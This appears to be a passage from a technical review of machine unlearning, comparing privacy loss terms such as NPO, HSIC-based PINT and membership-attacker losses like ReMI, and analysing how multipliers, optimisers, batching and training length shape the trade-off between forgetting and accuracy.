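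The privacy term has a definite minimum, but usually at the wrong prediction. When Khosrowshahli and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained network still classified 94% of the forgotten images correctly, so its predictions were far from the uniform reference of 10% per class. Their second reference is the network's average prediction on held-out data. If the held-out set contains equal numbers of each class, that average is also close to 10% per class, whereas a good target for one photograph has to depend on what the photograph shows.

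In practice, the second reference came closer to retraining. With that reference and a fixed multiplier, the network misclassified 7.3% of the forget set, compared with 5.7% for the retrained network and 1.0% with the uniform reference. The uniform reference produced too few errors because lowering a network's confidence doesn't necessarily change the class it predicts.

Yao aims for a range of losses instead of a single value. The privacy term for a forgotten text with average loss s per token is

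h(a − s) + γ × h(s − b)

where h is a smooth version of "the larger of zero and this number". The limits a and b come from the original model's losses on held-out texts with similar features, such as length and topic. In Yao's illustrative example, a is 1.4 and b is 2.2. With the settings from the news-article experiment, a text with a loss of 0.4 gets an upward push of 0.98, close to gradient ascent's 1. At a loss of 1.8 the push is 0.08, and at 3.0 the term pulls the loss back down with a strength of 0.48.

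For the news articles, Yao set a to the median held-out loss and b to the 90th percentile, so about 40% of held-out texts lie inside the band and 10% above it. After 40 steps, only 12.5% of the forgotten articles in a validation sample were inside the band and 30% were above it. Without the upper limit, 47% were above it. With a different random seed, 93% were still below the band after 50 steps. All the examples share the same model weights, so a step that brings one text into its band can carry another past it. Yao cautions that matching held-out losses does not certify that the data no longer influences the model.

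The privacy term in *BLADE* (2026) rewards uncertainty about the next token, but only until entropy reaches a chosen level below the maximum. Without that cap, the gradient would stay above zero until the model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which no useful language model would do.

### Three gradients for one photograph

The table compares gradients with respect to log p for the cat photograph. Training lowers p when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The original value of p is 0.9, and the target is the retrained network's value, 0.2.

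| Privacy term | p = 0.9 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ½(log p − log 0.2)² | 1.50 | 0 | −3.00 |
| ½(p − 0.2)² | 0.63 | 0 | −0.002 |

Only the two squared distances stop pushing the model at 0.2, where unlearning should end. Gradient ascent still pushes as strongly there as it did at the start. NPO with β = 1 keeps about a third of its initial strength, and with β = 0.1 it has hardly weakened.

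The last two rows have the same target but behave very differently when p overshoots it. At p = 0.01, the distance in log p pulls strongly back towards 0.2, but the distance in p hardly pulls at all, because changing the network's scores there barely changes p. A method that matches probabilities directly could therefore leave an over-forgotten photograph near p = 0.01 for a long time.

### What a large multiplier does

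To see how λ changes the final result, suppose the network can't distinguish the forgotten photograph from a group of blurry retain images, 20% labelled "cat" and 80% labelled "dog". The task term is the average cross-entropy loss on those retain images, which is lowest at p = 0.2. The next table gives the value of p that minimises the task term plus λ times each privacy term. The last column uses a mistaken target of 0.1.

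| λ | log p | NPO, β = 1 | Squared log distance to 0.2 | Squared log distance to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | no minimum | 0.068 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | no minimum | 0.009 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With log p, the multiplier determines whether training has an end point. Once λ exceeds 0.2, lowering p always reduces the privacy term by more than it raises the task term, so the sum has no minimum. A real network is more flexible than this example and can often treat the forgotten photograph separately from similar ones. Lowering p then raises the task term less, and even a small λ may leave the sum without a minimum. In that case, the result depends on when training stops, and λ mainly affects how fast p falls.

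NPO has a minimum for every λ, but the minimum moves further from the retrained network as λ grows. The weighted sum cannot be higher at its minimum than it was at the start, and the privacy term is bounded, so the task term can have risen by at most λ times the most the privacy term can fall. For NPO that fall is (2/β) × log 2, which is 1.4 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1. For the divergence from a uniform prediction over ten classes, it is at most 2.3. These are worst cases, but they show that a multiplier of 1 can allow very different increases in the task term, depending on which bounded privacy term is used.

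With the correct target, λ does not affect the end point, because both terms are lowest at the same place. A large λ only makes training follow the target more closely. The last column shows that when the target is wrong, a large λ reproduces its error. The resulting error is no larger than the target's, whereas gradient ascent has no such limit. The advice to use a large multiplier therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of the retrained model is, and a designer who doubts the estimate should choose a smaller multiplier. Very large multipliers can also make the gradient steps unstable, even when the target is right.

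### A penalty on statistical dependence

PINT takes a different approach to language models. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, start from how a model recites a memorised text. It turns the words so far into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next token from that. If the representations carry no information about the next tokens, the model can't recite the text. The privacy term measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

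HSIC = (1/m²) × tr(KHLH)

Here m is the number of token positions in a batch of forgotten text. K is an m × m table of similarities between representations, with entries between 0 and 1. L has a 1 wherever two positions have the same next token and a 0 elsewhere. H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose a batch has four positions, two followed by the token "florist" and two by "doctor". If the two representations before "florist" are identical, the two before "doctor" are identical, and the "florist" and "doctor" representations have zero similarity to each other, HSIC is 0.25. If instead each token follows one representation of each kind, knowing the representation doesn't help predict the next token, and HSIC is 0. In this example, the gradient step pushes apart representations that share a next token and pulls together those that don't. The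 effect on each pair also depends on how similar the two representations already are.

HSIC lies between 0 and 1 with these similarity measures, and for the full distribution it is zero exactly when representations and next tokens are independent. Shkabrii and colleagues also connect it to exact memorisation, the share of tokens in the forgotten text that the model predicts correctly. They prove that

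exact memorisation − chance level ≤ C × √HSIC

The chance level is how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set, which is about 1% on TOFU. The factor C depends on the model and could grow as HSIC falls, which would weaken the bound. In the reported experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the improvement.

The full loss adds a privacy term, λ × HSIC, to the squared distance between the new and original representations on the retain set. The privacy term is bounded, but the retrained model does not minimize it. A model that has never seen a text can still predict many of its words from grammar and general knowledge, so its representations depend on the next tokens. Pushing HSIC to zero would also remove that ability on the forgotten text.

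The answers that Shkabrii and colleagues collected on TOFU fit this. With a weak λ, the model often still gave the facts it was meant to unlearn. With a moderate λ, many answers were fluent but invented, much like a retrained model's, and some were garbled. With a strong λ, the model mostly gave no answer. An empty answer reveals no facts, but it is a form of over-unlearning, because a retrained model would have given an answer.

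PINT does well when λ is chosen carefully. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods and scored each method by the area under its best trade-offs between forgetting and general ability, where 1 is ideal. PINT averaged 0.95 and the best alternative 0.90. PINT's lead was largest on training examples with added random noise, where the correct amount of remaining trace is known to be zero. It made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's general ability, compared with 63% for the next best method.

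In another test, the model had to forget the occupations of invented people but remember their fields of study. PINT brought accuracy on occupations close to random guessing and kept 97% accuracy on fields of study. RMU, a method that pushes all representations of the forget set towards one random point, also removed the occupations, but its accuracy on fields of study fell to 19%. Removing only the link between a representation and the next token seems to harm related facts less than erasing the differences between representations.

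## Putting a membership attacker into the loss

The privacy terms so far apply a fixed formula to the model's outputs or representations. Another approach trains a classifier for membership inference and uses its score as the privacy term, so that the model trains until the attack stops working. This is appealing because researchers often test unlearning with membership inference anyway, but the term covers only what this particular attacker can detect.

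### How ReMI works

Sula, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Silver Linings in the Shadows*, proposed a method of this type called ReMI, short for reverse membership inference. It has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on images from its training data and on images it has never seen. Record the predicted probabilities, the predicted label, the loss and the gradient for each image.
2. Train a second network, G, to tell the two groups apart from these records. Its score g lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the image was probably in the training data.
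3. Keep G fixed and adjust the first network's weights to minimise the combined loss.

The combined loss is

λ₁ × (loss on the forget set + loss on held-out data) + λ₂ × (−log(1 − g))

where g is the score on the forget set and λ₁ = 1 − λ₂.

An attacker needs a copy of the network to calculate gradients, so Sula and colleagues call this version of G "white-box". A "black-box" version uses only the network's outputs and the loss. An outsider would usually have to train G on a "shadow" network, which imitates the real one using similar data. A company can use its own training data instead. Sula and colleagues found that this worked about equally well and used it for most of their unlearning runs.

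The task term is unusual because it leaves out the retain set and includes the forget set, so the network is trained to keep classifying the forgotten images correctly. A retrained network would usually get some of them wrong, but this term is lowest when the network gets every one right with full confidence. A very low loss is also a typical sign that an image was used in training, so the two terms often work against each other. Sula and colleagues report accuracy after unlearning only for test images, so it is unclear how many forgotten images their networks still classified correctly.

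Another problem is that the network now trains on the held-out images, so they are no longer held-out data. Sula and colleagues attribute small gains in test accuracy on one data set to these images. They also mention the test set as a possible source of the images, and if they used it, their accuracy figures are too high.

### From matching unseen data to a score of zero

Sula and colleagues start from a sensible goal. After unlearning, G's scores on the forget set should have the same distribution as its scores on unseen data had before:

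KL( scores on the forget set ‖ scores on unseen data ) = 0

They get from this to −log(1 − g) in four steps:

1. They replace the KL divergence, which is an average of log ratios, with the log ratio at a single score. They call this an upper bound, but it can't be one in general, because a single log ratio can be negative and a KL divergence cannot.
2. They assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same variance σ², centred at μ_f for the forget set and μ_o for unseen data. Writing g_o for a score on unseen data, the log ratio becomes −(g − μ_f)²/(2σ²) + (g_o − μ_o)²/(2σ²).
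3. They drop the second part, because unlearning doesn't change it.
4. They replace the remaining square with a logarithm, which gives −log(μ_f − g), and set μ_f to 1 because scores on the forget set are close to 1 before unlearning.

The third step removes μ_o, so the loss no longer depends on how G scores unseen data. The remaining term falls as g moves away from its old value and is lowest at g = 0. This step was unnecessary because, under the same bell-curve assumption, the KL divergence is exactly (m − μ_o)²/(2σ²), where m is the mean score on the forget set, and this is smallest when m = μ_o.

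Suppose G gives unseen images an average score of 0.3. If G calculates g from a raw score with the usual logistic function, the gradient of −log(1 − g) with respect to the raw score is g. The gradient is 0.99 when g is 0.99, and it is still 0.3 when g reaches 0.3, where it should be zero. It shrinks as g approaches zero, much as NPO's gradient shrinks with p, so this term also slows over-unlearning without preventing it.

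How much this matters depends on the attacker. In an illustration by Sula and colleagues, unseen images scored about 0.05% on average, so zero was nearly the right target. A weaker attacker would give many unseen images middling scores, so a forget set with every score near zero would stand out.

### Results with λ₂ at 0.98

Sula and colleagues tested ReMI on four image data sets and four network architectures, with forget sets of 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the training data. They filled the forget sets with images that G had already scored as likely training images. This selection partly explains why attack success was near 100% before unlearning.

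Sula and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.98 for all 16 pairs of data set and architecture. This made the privacy term's weight 49 times the task term's, but it need not give the privacy term 98% of the influence, because the two gradients can differ in size. The learning rate varied from 0.0005 to 0.1. They say they searched for good values of both settings, but they show no results for any other λ₂, so the paper gives no evidence of how the multiplier affects the balance between accuracy and privacy.

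Attack success here means the share of the forget set that the attacker labels as training data. On ResNet18, a common image network, white-box attack success fell from about 100% to 1% or less in 14 of 16 tests, and test accuracy never fell by more than two points. In the other two tests, with forget sets of 57 and 40 images, attack success was still 5% and 10%.

ReMI did much worse on the older VGG19 architecture, where attack success after unlearning ranged from 11% to 77%. Sula and colleagues suggest that VGG19 is harder to adjust because it lacks ResNet18's shortcuts between layers, which make the loss change more smoothly. The table gives the VGG19 results on CIFAR-10, where attack success was 100% before unlearning.

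| Forget set | Learning rate | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 72% | 62% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 72% | 60% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.05 | 73% | 61% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 73% | 75% | 14% |

The paper's text gives the largest drop in accuracy as under 10%, but its figures show drops of up to 12 points. The three large drops all came with learning rates of 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.001, accuracy rose slightly and attack success was the lowest of the four runs. The size of the forget set also changed, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but the multiplier can't explain the difference because it was the same in every run.

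A more serious gap is that Sula and colleagues don't report attack success for retrained networks, so a result of 0% could mean either successful unlearning or over-unlearning. They do compare ReMI with retraining on an "efficacy score", which estimates how much information a model reveals about the forget set. ReMI scored better than retraining in various settings, but that is more a reason to suspect over-unlearning than evidence of success.

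ReMI is usually moderately faster than retraining. On a data set of faces, it took an average of 268 seconds, compared with 934 for retraining. Calculating the attacker's part of the loss took 196 of those 268 seconds. ReMI was slower in one of the 16 tests.

### Testing with a different attacker

A real attacker is unlikely to use the same classifier as the company. Sula and colleagues therefore unlearned with one version of G in the loss and tested with the other. Before unlearning, the black-box attacker recognised 100% of the images to be forgotten and the white-box attacker 92.5%.

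| Forget set | Black-box success after unlearning with white-box G | White-box success after unlearning with black-box G |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 25% | 42.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 92.5% |

Unlearning against the white-box attacker gave some protection from the black-box one. Unlearning against the black-box attacker mostly failed to protect against the white-box one, and in one case white-box success rose. This makes sense because the white-box attacker also uses gradients, and a loss built on the black-box attacker doesn't directly hide traces in them. A large λ₂ therefore protects mainly against the attacker used in the loss.

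These figures are rough. They are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be in a test on 40 images, and with so few images, chance could easily shift a result by 8 points. The 40% is also hard to interpret without a retrained network to compare it with, since a black-box attacker might wrongly label 40% of unseen images as training data.

### Retraining the attacker as the model changes

Another limitation of ReMI's attacker is that it never adapts. Suppose an attacker can see only whether a network is confident about an image. Before unlearning, the network is confident about 90% of the forget set and 60% of unseen images. The best attacker guesses that confident images come from the forget set, and is right 65% of the time if both groups are equally likely. Unlearning then lowers the network's confidence on the forget set and leaves its confidence on unseen images unchanged.

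| Forget-set images with confident predictions | Fixed attacker is right | Retrained attacker is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 65% |
| 0% | 20% | 80% |

Unlearning should stop at 60%, where the two groups look the same. A fixed attacker keeps getting worse past 60%, so a loss based on its success keeps falling. A retrained attacker reverses its rule and classifies images with low confidence as members of the forget set. Its success is lowest at 60%, so a privacy term based on it reaches its minimum where unlearning should stop.

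Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, used this idea in ordinary training, before it reached unlearning. They minimise

classification loss + λ × (the highest gain that any attacker can achieve)

The attacker's gain is half the average of log h over training examples plus half the average of log(1 − h) over unseen ones, where h is the attacker's score. This is called min-max training because the classifier minimises a quantity that the attacker maximises. In practice, several steps to improve the attacker alternate with one step to improve the classifier.

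For a given classifier, the best attacker's score is

h = p / (p + p′)

where p is the probability of seeing that output for a training example and p′ is the probability of seeing it for an unseen one. If the two always match, h is 0.5 and the gain is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A perfect attacker has a gain of 0. The privacy term can therefore fall by at most 0.69, and at the exact minimum of the weighted sum the task term can have risen by at most 0.69λ. No such modest limit applies to ReMI. Its privacy term is 4.6 when g is 0.99, and with a ratio of 49 between the multipliers, the same argument allows the task term to rise by 226.

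Nasr and colleagues also varied λ. The next table shows their results for a classifier that sorts shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases.

| λ | Attacker is right | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.0% | 78.3% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 77.4% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 70.1% | 76.3% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers test accuracy by 1.8 points and the attacker's success by 10.6 points. Raising it from 3 to 10 lowers accuracy by another 6.4 points but the attacker's success by only 1.2, so a value around 3 looks like a sensible choice here. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, brought the attacker down to the same 50.6% only when test accuracy had fallen to 32.1%.

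The amount of unseen data also matters. With 1,000 unseen examples for training the attacker, the final attack was still right 59.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% with 30,000. The test attacker had the same design as the training attacker, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against a different kind of attack.

### A new auditor in every epoch

Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, apply the same principle to unlearning. Their loss is

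loss on the retain set + α × the auditor's success

The auditor is a support vector machine that separates two groups with a straight boundary. It trains on some of the model's outputs for forget-set and test images, then classifies the rest as forget-set or test. In every epoch, the model first takes a step to lower the retain loss. A new auditor then trains on the model's current outputs, and the model takes a step to lower that auditor's success.

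The second step has to account for how the auditor's boundary changes when the model's outputs change, since the auditor learns the boundary from those outputs. Di and colleagues calculate this change from the equations that the best boundary must satisfy. When the outputs change slightly, the boundary must change so that the equations still hold, and solving for that change gives the gradient. The computation grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem. This is one reason to use a simple auditor, since unlearning is pointless if it takes longer than retraining.

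In the main experiments, the models had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Di and colleagues set α to 1.

| Data set | Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the forget set | Membership attack is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 92.9% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Further training on the retain set only | 91.1% | 98.5% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unlearned with the auditor | 89.4% | 93.5% | 52.0% |
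| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 70.4% | 69.3% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Further training on the retain set only | 71.2% | 99.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unlearned with the auditor | 63.8% | 72.4% | 54.1% |

On both data sets, the auditor brought the model's behaviour on the forget set close to that of the retrained model, but test accuracy was lower than with retraining, by almost seven points on CIFAR-100. Unlearning took 1.5 minutes on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the time for retraining, and 3.1 minutes on CIFAR-100, about a quarter. The auditor may not have caused all of the lost accuracy. When Di and colleagues compared α = 1 with α = 0, the auditor improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made the losses on forgotten and test images more alike.

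The effect of α is less clear once it is above zero. Di and colleagues tried seven values from 0.05 to 5 and found no consistent movement towards the retrained model across all their measures. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of α. That helps someone who just wants a reasonable result, but it also makes α an unreliable way to trade accuracy for privacy, at least over this range.

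The method also has the wrong target when the forget set is a whole class. On a network retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the membership attack was right 99% of the time, because the forgotten images all belonged to the class left out of training, while most test images did not. Reducing the attack's accuracy would move the model away from the retrained one.

### A target of 0.5 and no multiplier

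Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, avoid adding a privacy term to the task term. Two procedures take turns adjusting the same weights. The first lowers the classification loss on the retain set and brings the model's outputs closer to those of a reference model, which they train on a fifth of the retain set. The second minimises

|attacker's score − 0.5|

As with SCRUB, the balance depends on the learning rate and on how many steps each procedure takes. Liu and colleagues use λ for the target score, not for a multiplier. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the attacker's score ended closest to 0.5 when the target was 0.5.

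Their attacker compares the outputs of the original and unlearned models to detect which examples the company deleted. Most unlearning tests don't cover this threat, and retraining doesn't protect against it. On census data, the attacker's score after retraining was about as far from 0.5 as possible. A company that must hide the deletion itself therefore can't use the retrained model as its standard.

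Liu and colleagues' algorithm starts with a trained attacker and never retrains it, although they describe the method as a game. The target of 0.5 gives the privacy term a stopping point, which −log(1 − g) lacks. On the three image data sets, the score ended about 0.2 away from that target. They also tested the models with a standard membership attack that was not used in the unlearning. It labelled between 0% and 4% of the forget set as training data, compared with 48% to 62% for retrained models.

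With 1% of CIFAR-10 to forget, the attack labelled 4% of the forget set as training data after Liu and colleagues' unlearning and 51% after retraining. They conclude that their model contains less information about the forget set than a retrained one, but a result this far below the retrained model's is over-unlearning. If the attack also labels around 51% of unseen images as training data when run on the unlearned model, an attacker who reverses its labels would be right about 74% of the time, even though unlearning brought the original attacker's score towards 0.5.

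The accuracy results are also hard to judge. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the unlearned model reached 48.7%, close to the retrained model's 49.8%, and took about one thirty-eighth of the time, but the original model had 56.4%. Removing 1% of the data shouldn't lower accuracy by almost seven points, so the retrained model was probably a poor baseline.

### Matching losses without an attacker

*Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster* (2025) replaces the trained attacker with a direct comparison of losses. Its privacy term is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the distribution of losses on the forget set is from the distribution of losses on test images of the same classes. The term is zero when the two distributions match, and it restores the comparison with unseen data that Sula and colleagues dropped from their derivation. A multiplier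 λ still sets the term's weight. The method gave competitive results after about one epoch, but because the term compares only losses, an attacker who looks at gradients might still find traces of the forget set.

Unlearning may not need an attacker-based privacy term to resist membership attacks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al. (2025), in *Not All Wrong Is Bad*, continue training the model on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. They choose the ones closest to the forgotten images, so that the model changes mainly around those images and stays accurate elsewhere. After the model had forgotten a random tenth of CIFAR-10, leading membership attacks did no better than guessing. This is better evidence of privacy than resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. However, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine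 Unlearning* (2025) argues that attacks on randomly chosen examples can't fully reveal leakage, and the audits in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found far more leakage from uncertified methods than from certified ones.

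## What fixed multipliers do during training

As ReMI's multiplier of 0.98 illustrated, a multiplier doesn't show a term's influence by itself. With a weighted sum, each gradient step changes the weights by

−η × (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient of the task term and g₂ the gradient of the privacy term. A term's pull on the weights is its multiplier times the length, or norm, of its gradient. Suppose g₁ has norm 1 and g₂ has norm 0.02. With multipliers of 0.02 and 0.98, the task term's pull is 0.02 and the privacy term's is 0.0196, so the two are nearly equal. If both gradients had norm 1, the privacy term would pull 49 times as hard.

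### How the pulls change

Even with fixed multipliers, the relative influence of the loss terms shifts during training because their gradients change at every step. PINT, the method from Shkabrii and colleagues, is an extreme case. At the start, the representations on the retain set haven't moved, so the task term has no gradient, and the first step comes entirely from the privacy term for any λ above zero. The task term starts to counteract the privacy term only after the model has changed. Cross-entropy loss behaves similarly when a network already classifies its retain set correctly and with high confidence.

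Whether a term falls also depends on the angle between the gradients. If c is the cosine of that angle, a small step changes the task term by about

−η × (norm of g₁) × (task pull + c × privacy pull)

With c = −0.5, a single step lowers both the task term and the privacy term when the stronger pull is less than twice the weaker one. When it is more than twice as strong, the step raises the term with the weaker pull.

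If training settles, it does so where λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ = 0, so the two weighted gradients are equal and opposite whatever the multipliers are. If the privacy multiplier is 49 times the task multiplier, the task gradient at that point is 49 times as long as the privacy gradient. As in the Forgetting Lagrangian, the multipliers set the rate at which one term is traded for the other, not each term's share of the influence. Khosrowshahli and colleagues note that this balance is necessary for a point to be on the Pareto front but not sufficient.

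Two multipliers that add up to 1 are also easy to misread, because a small change in their values can greatly change their ratio. Raising one from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles its ratio to the other, from 49 to 99. When the multipliers start out equal, doubling the ratio requires raising one from 0.5 to about 0.67.

A multiplier's effect can also differ from what the name of its loss suggests. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model on reasoning-based target answers and adds α times a gradient-ascent loss. The name suggests more forgetting, but the loss also contains a retain term. When α rose from 0.3 to 1, the retention score tended to rise and the unlearning score to fall. The best balance came at 0.1.

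### Learning rate and optimiser

Under plain gradient descent, doubling both multipliers has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. When the task multiplier is fixed at 1, raising the other multiplier, λ, changes the balance between the two loss terms and usually makes the steps longer. A sweep over λ at one learning rate therefore usually changes the step size as well as the balance.

Most language-model experiments use Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step for each weight separately:

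step = η × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

Here m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and its square. Doubling both multipliers doubles m and √v, so the step hardly changes. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling the gradients is equivalent to scaling the learning rate for plain gradient descent but not for Adam.

Because Adam scales the step for each weight separately, it can also cancel a multiplier on one term. If a weight affects only the privacy term, its m and √v are both proportional to λ₂, so it moves about as fast with λ₂ = 0.01 as with λ₂ = 0.99. The multipliers set the balance only for weights that affect both terms. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found this pattern in a toy experiment with two depth-estimation tasks. Rescaling the losses made no difference in the single-task output layers when the tasks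 shared an Adam optimiser, and no difference anywhere in the network when each task had its own. An unlearning method that gives each term its own Adam optimiser therefore has to set the balance with learning rates or step counts.

The best multiplier can also depend on the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues from theory that this method allows successful unlearning with a much smaller retain multiplier than ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs.

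Even with the multipliers fixed, the learning rate affects how far forgetting goes. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) ran GradDiff on a language model at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00007. The forget loss rose from 3.5 to between 30.6 and 34.7, with higher final losses at higher learning rates. The retain loss rose only from 4.94 to between 4.99 and 5.06. All of these runs over-unlearned by a wide margin, since a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5.

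### Set sizes, batches and training length

A formula that adds up losses instead of averaging them contains a hidden multiplier. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AdaProb*, first choose a target prediction for every image and then train the network to match the targets. They choose the targets by minimising

sum of divergences on the forget set + λ × sum of divergences on the retain set

where each divergence is the KL divergence between an image's target and the original network's prediction. In their small experiment, the forget set has 25 of 500 images. With λ = 1, the average divergence on the retain set therefore counts 19 times as much as the average on the forget set. In a larger experiment the forget set is 100 images, or 0.25% of the data, and the same λ gives a ratio of 399.

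Units can have a similar effect. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that if a forecasting model computes squared error in the original units, multiplying one series by 10 multiplies its gradient by 100. It also surveys 24 forecasting models and finds that the papers for only 9 of them state whether the loss uses original or rescaled units.

The way batches are drawn also affects the weight of the privacy term. Suppose the company with 50,000 photographs and 100 to forget draws 128 photographs at random for each step. About 77% of the batches will contain no forget-set photographs. If the privacy term is an average over the forget-set photographs in the batch, and zero when there are none, its average weight is only about 23% of λ. The company could instead draw 64 photographs from each set at every step. The privacy term would then have its full weight,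 but one pass through the retain set would use each forget-set photograph about 500 times.

The length of training determines whether λ controls where a weight ends up or just how fast it moves. Suppose the privacy term pushes a single weight with a constant force of λ, and the task term is quadratic with a curvature of 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight's distance from its starting value after t steps is (λ/4) × (1 − 0.96ᵗ).

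| Steps | Distance with λ = 1 | Distance with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 0.246 | 0.492 |
| 200 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

In a short run, doubling the number of steps has almost the same effect as doubling the multiplier λ. After 100 steps, further training changes little and λ determines the result. Many unlearning runs are short because they have to be much faster than retraining, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

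### Outcomes that no weighted sum selects

Even with unlimited training and a perfect optimiser, a weighted sum can miss good outcomes. Suppose three models are available, with these losses:

| Model | Task loss | Leakage | Weighted sum if λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | λ₂ |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | λ₁ |

No model beats another on both measures, so all three are on the Pareto front. But the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂ is never more than 0.5, so either A or C always has a lower weighted sum than B. As λ₂ passes 0.5, the choice switches directly from A to C. Someone who wants the lowest leakage with a task loss of at most 0.7 should choose B, but minimizing the weighted sum never selects it, whatever the multipliers. If B scored 0.4 on both measures, any λ₂ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

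The difference comes from the shape of the front. B lies above the straight line between A and C, so the front bulges away from the ideal point, where both measures are zero. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that weighted sums can find only the convex part of a front, which excludes bulges like this one.

This problem can't arise if both losses are convex functions of the model's weights. Averaging the weights of A and C would then give a model with a task loss and a leakage of at most 0.5 each, which is better than B on both measures. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) sets out the general result that, with convex losses, every point on the front minimises some weighted sum. A full sweep of the multipliers can therefore explore the whole front, and no other algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Where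 the front is straight, however, many points on it minimise the weighted sum for the same ratio of multipliers.

The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss part of the front even for two-layer linear networks. Unlearning by gradient ascent also breaks the guarantee for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, because it turns a convex loss into a concave one.

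These three papers are about training one model on several tasks, and it's unclear how often fronts in unlearning have parts that a weighted sum can't reach. Khosrowshahli and colleagues cite this problem as one reason to recombine the gradients at every step instead of fixing a multiplier. If a sweep of λ jumps from high leakage to low accuracy, trying finer values may not fill the gap.

### Sweeps on language models

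A language model for a clinic or a maths classroom needs only a narrow range of abilities. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, therefore train models to forget everything except medicine or mathematics. Their loss is

λ × forget term + (1 − λ) × retain term

The forget term pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on text it generated itself. The retain term is the cross-entropy loss on medical or mathematical questions and answers. Sasaki and colleagues tested two Llama and two OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and measured the percentage of harmful requests that drew harmful answers. Reducing harmful answers is a different goal from hiding membership in the training data, but the sweep still shows the effect of changing the multiplier. The table gives the percentage for 217 harmful questions put to the medical models.

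| Model | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | – |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions changed little. The largest fall was in the bigger OLMo model, from 48.0% at λ = 0.2 to 44.8% at λ = 0.95. In the mathematical version, harmful answers stayed at or below 1% for every model and λ. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of λ.

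That seems fair for three of the four models, but the test is fairly easy to pass. From 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio of the multipliers changes only 16-fold. The forget term also has a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. And once the percentage of harmful answers reaches zero, it can't reflect any further forgetting.

The smaller OLMo model is the exception. In medicine it needed λ = 0.95 (a ratio of 19) to bring harmful answers close to zero, while in mathematics λ = 0.2 (a ratio of 0.25) was enough. However, in medicine, both accuracy scores and three of the four harm scores are identical at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, which would be unlikely if λ had any real effect on those runs.

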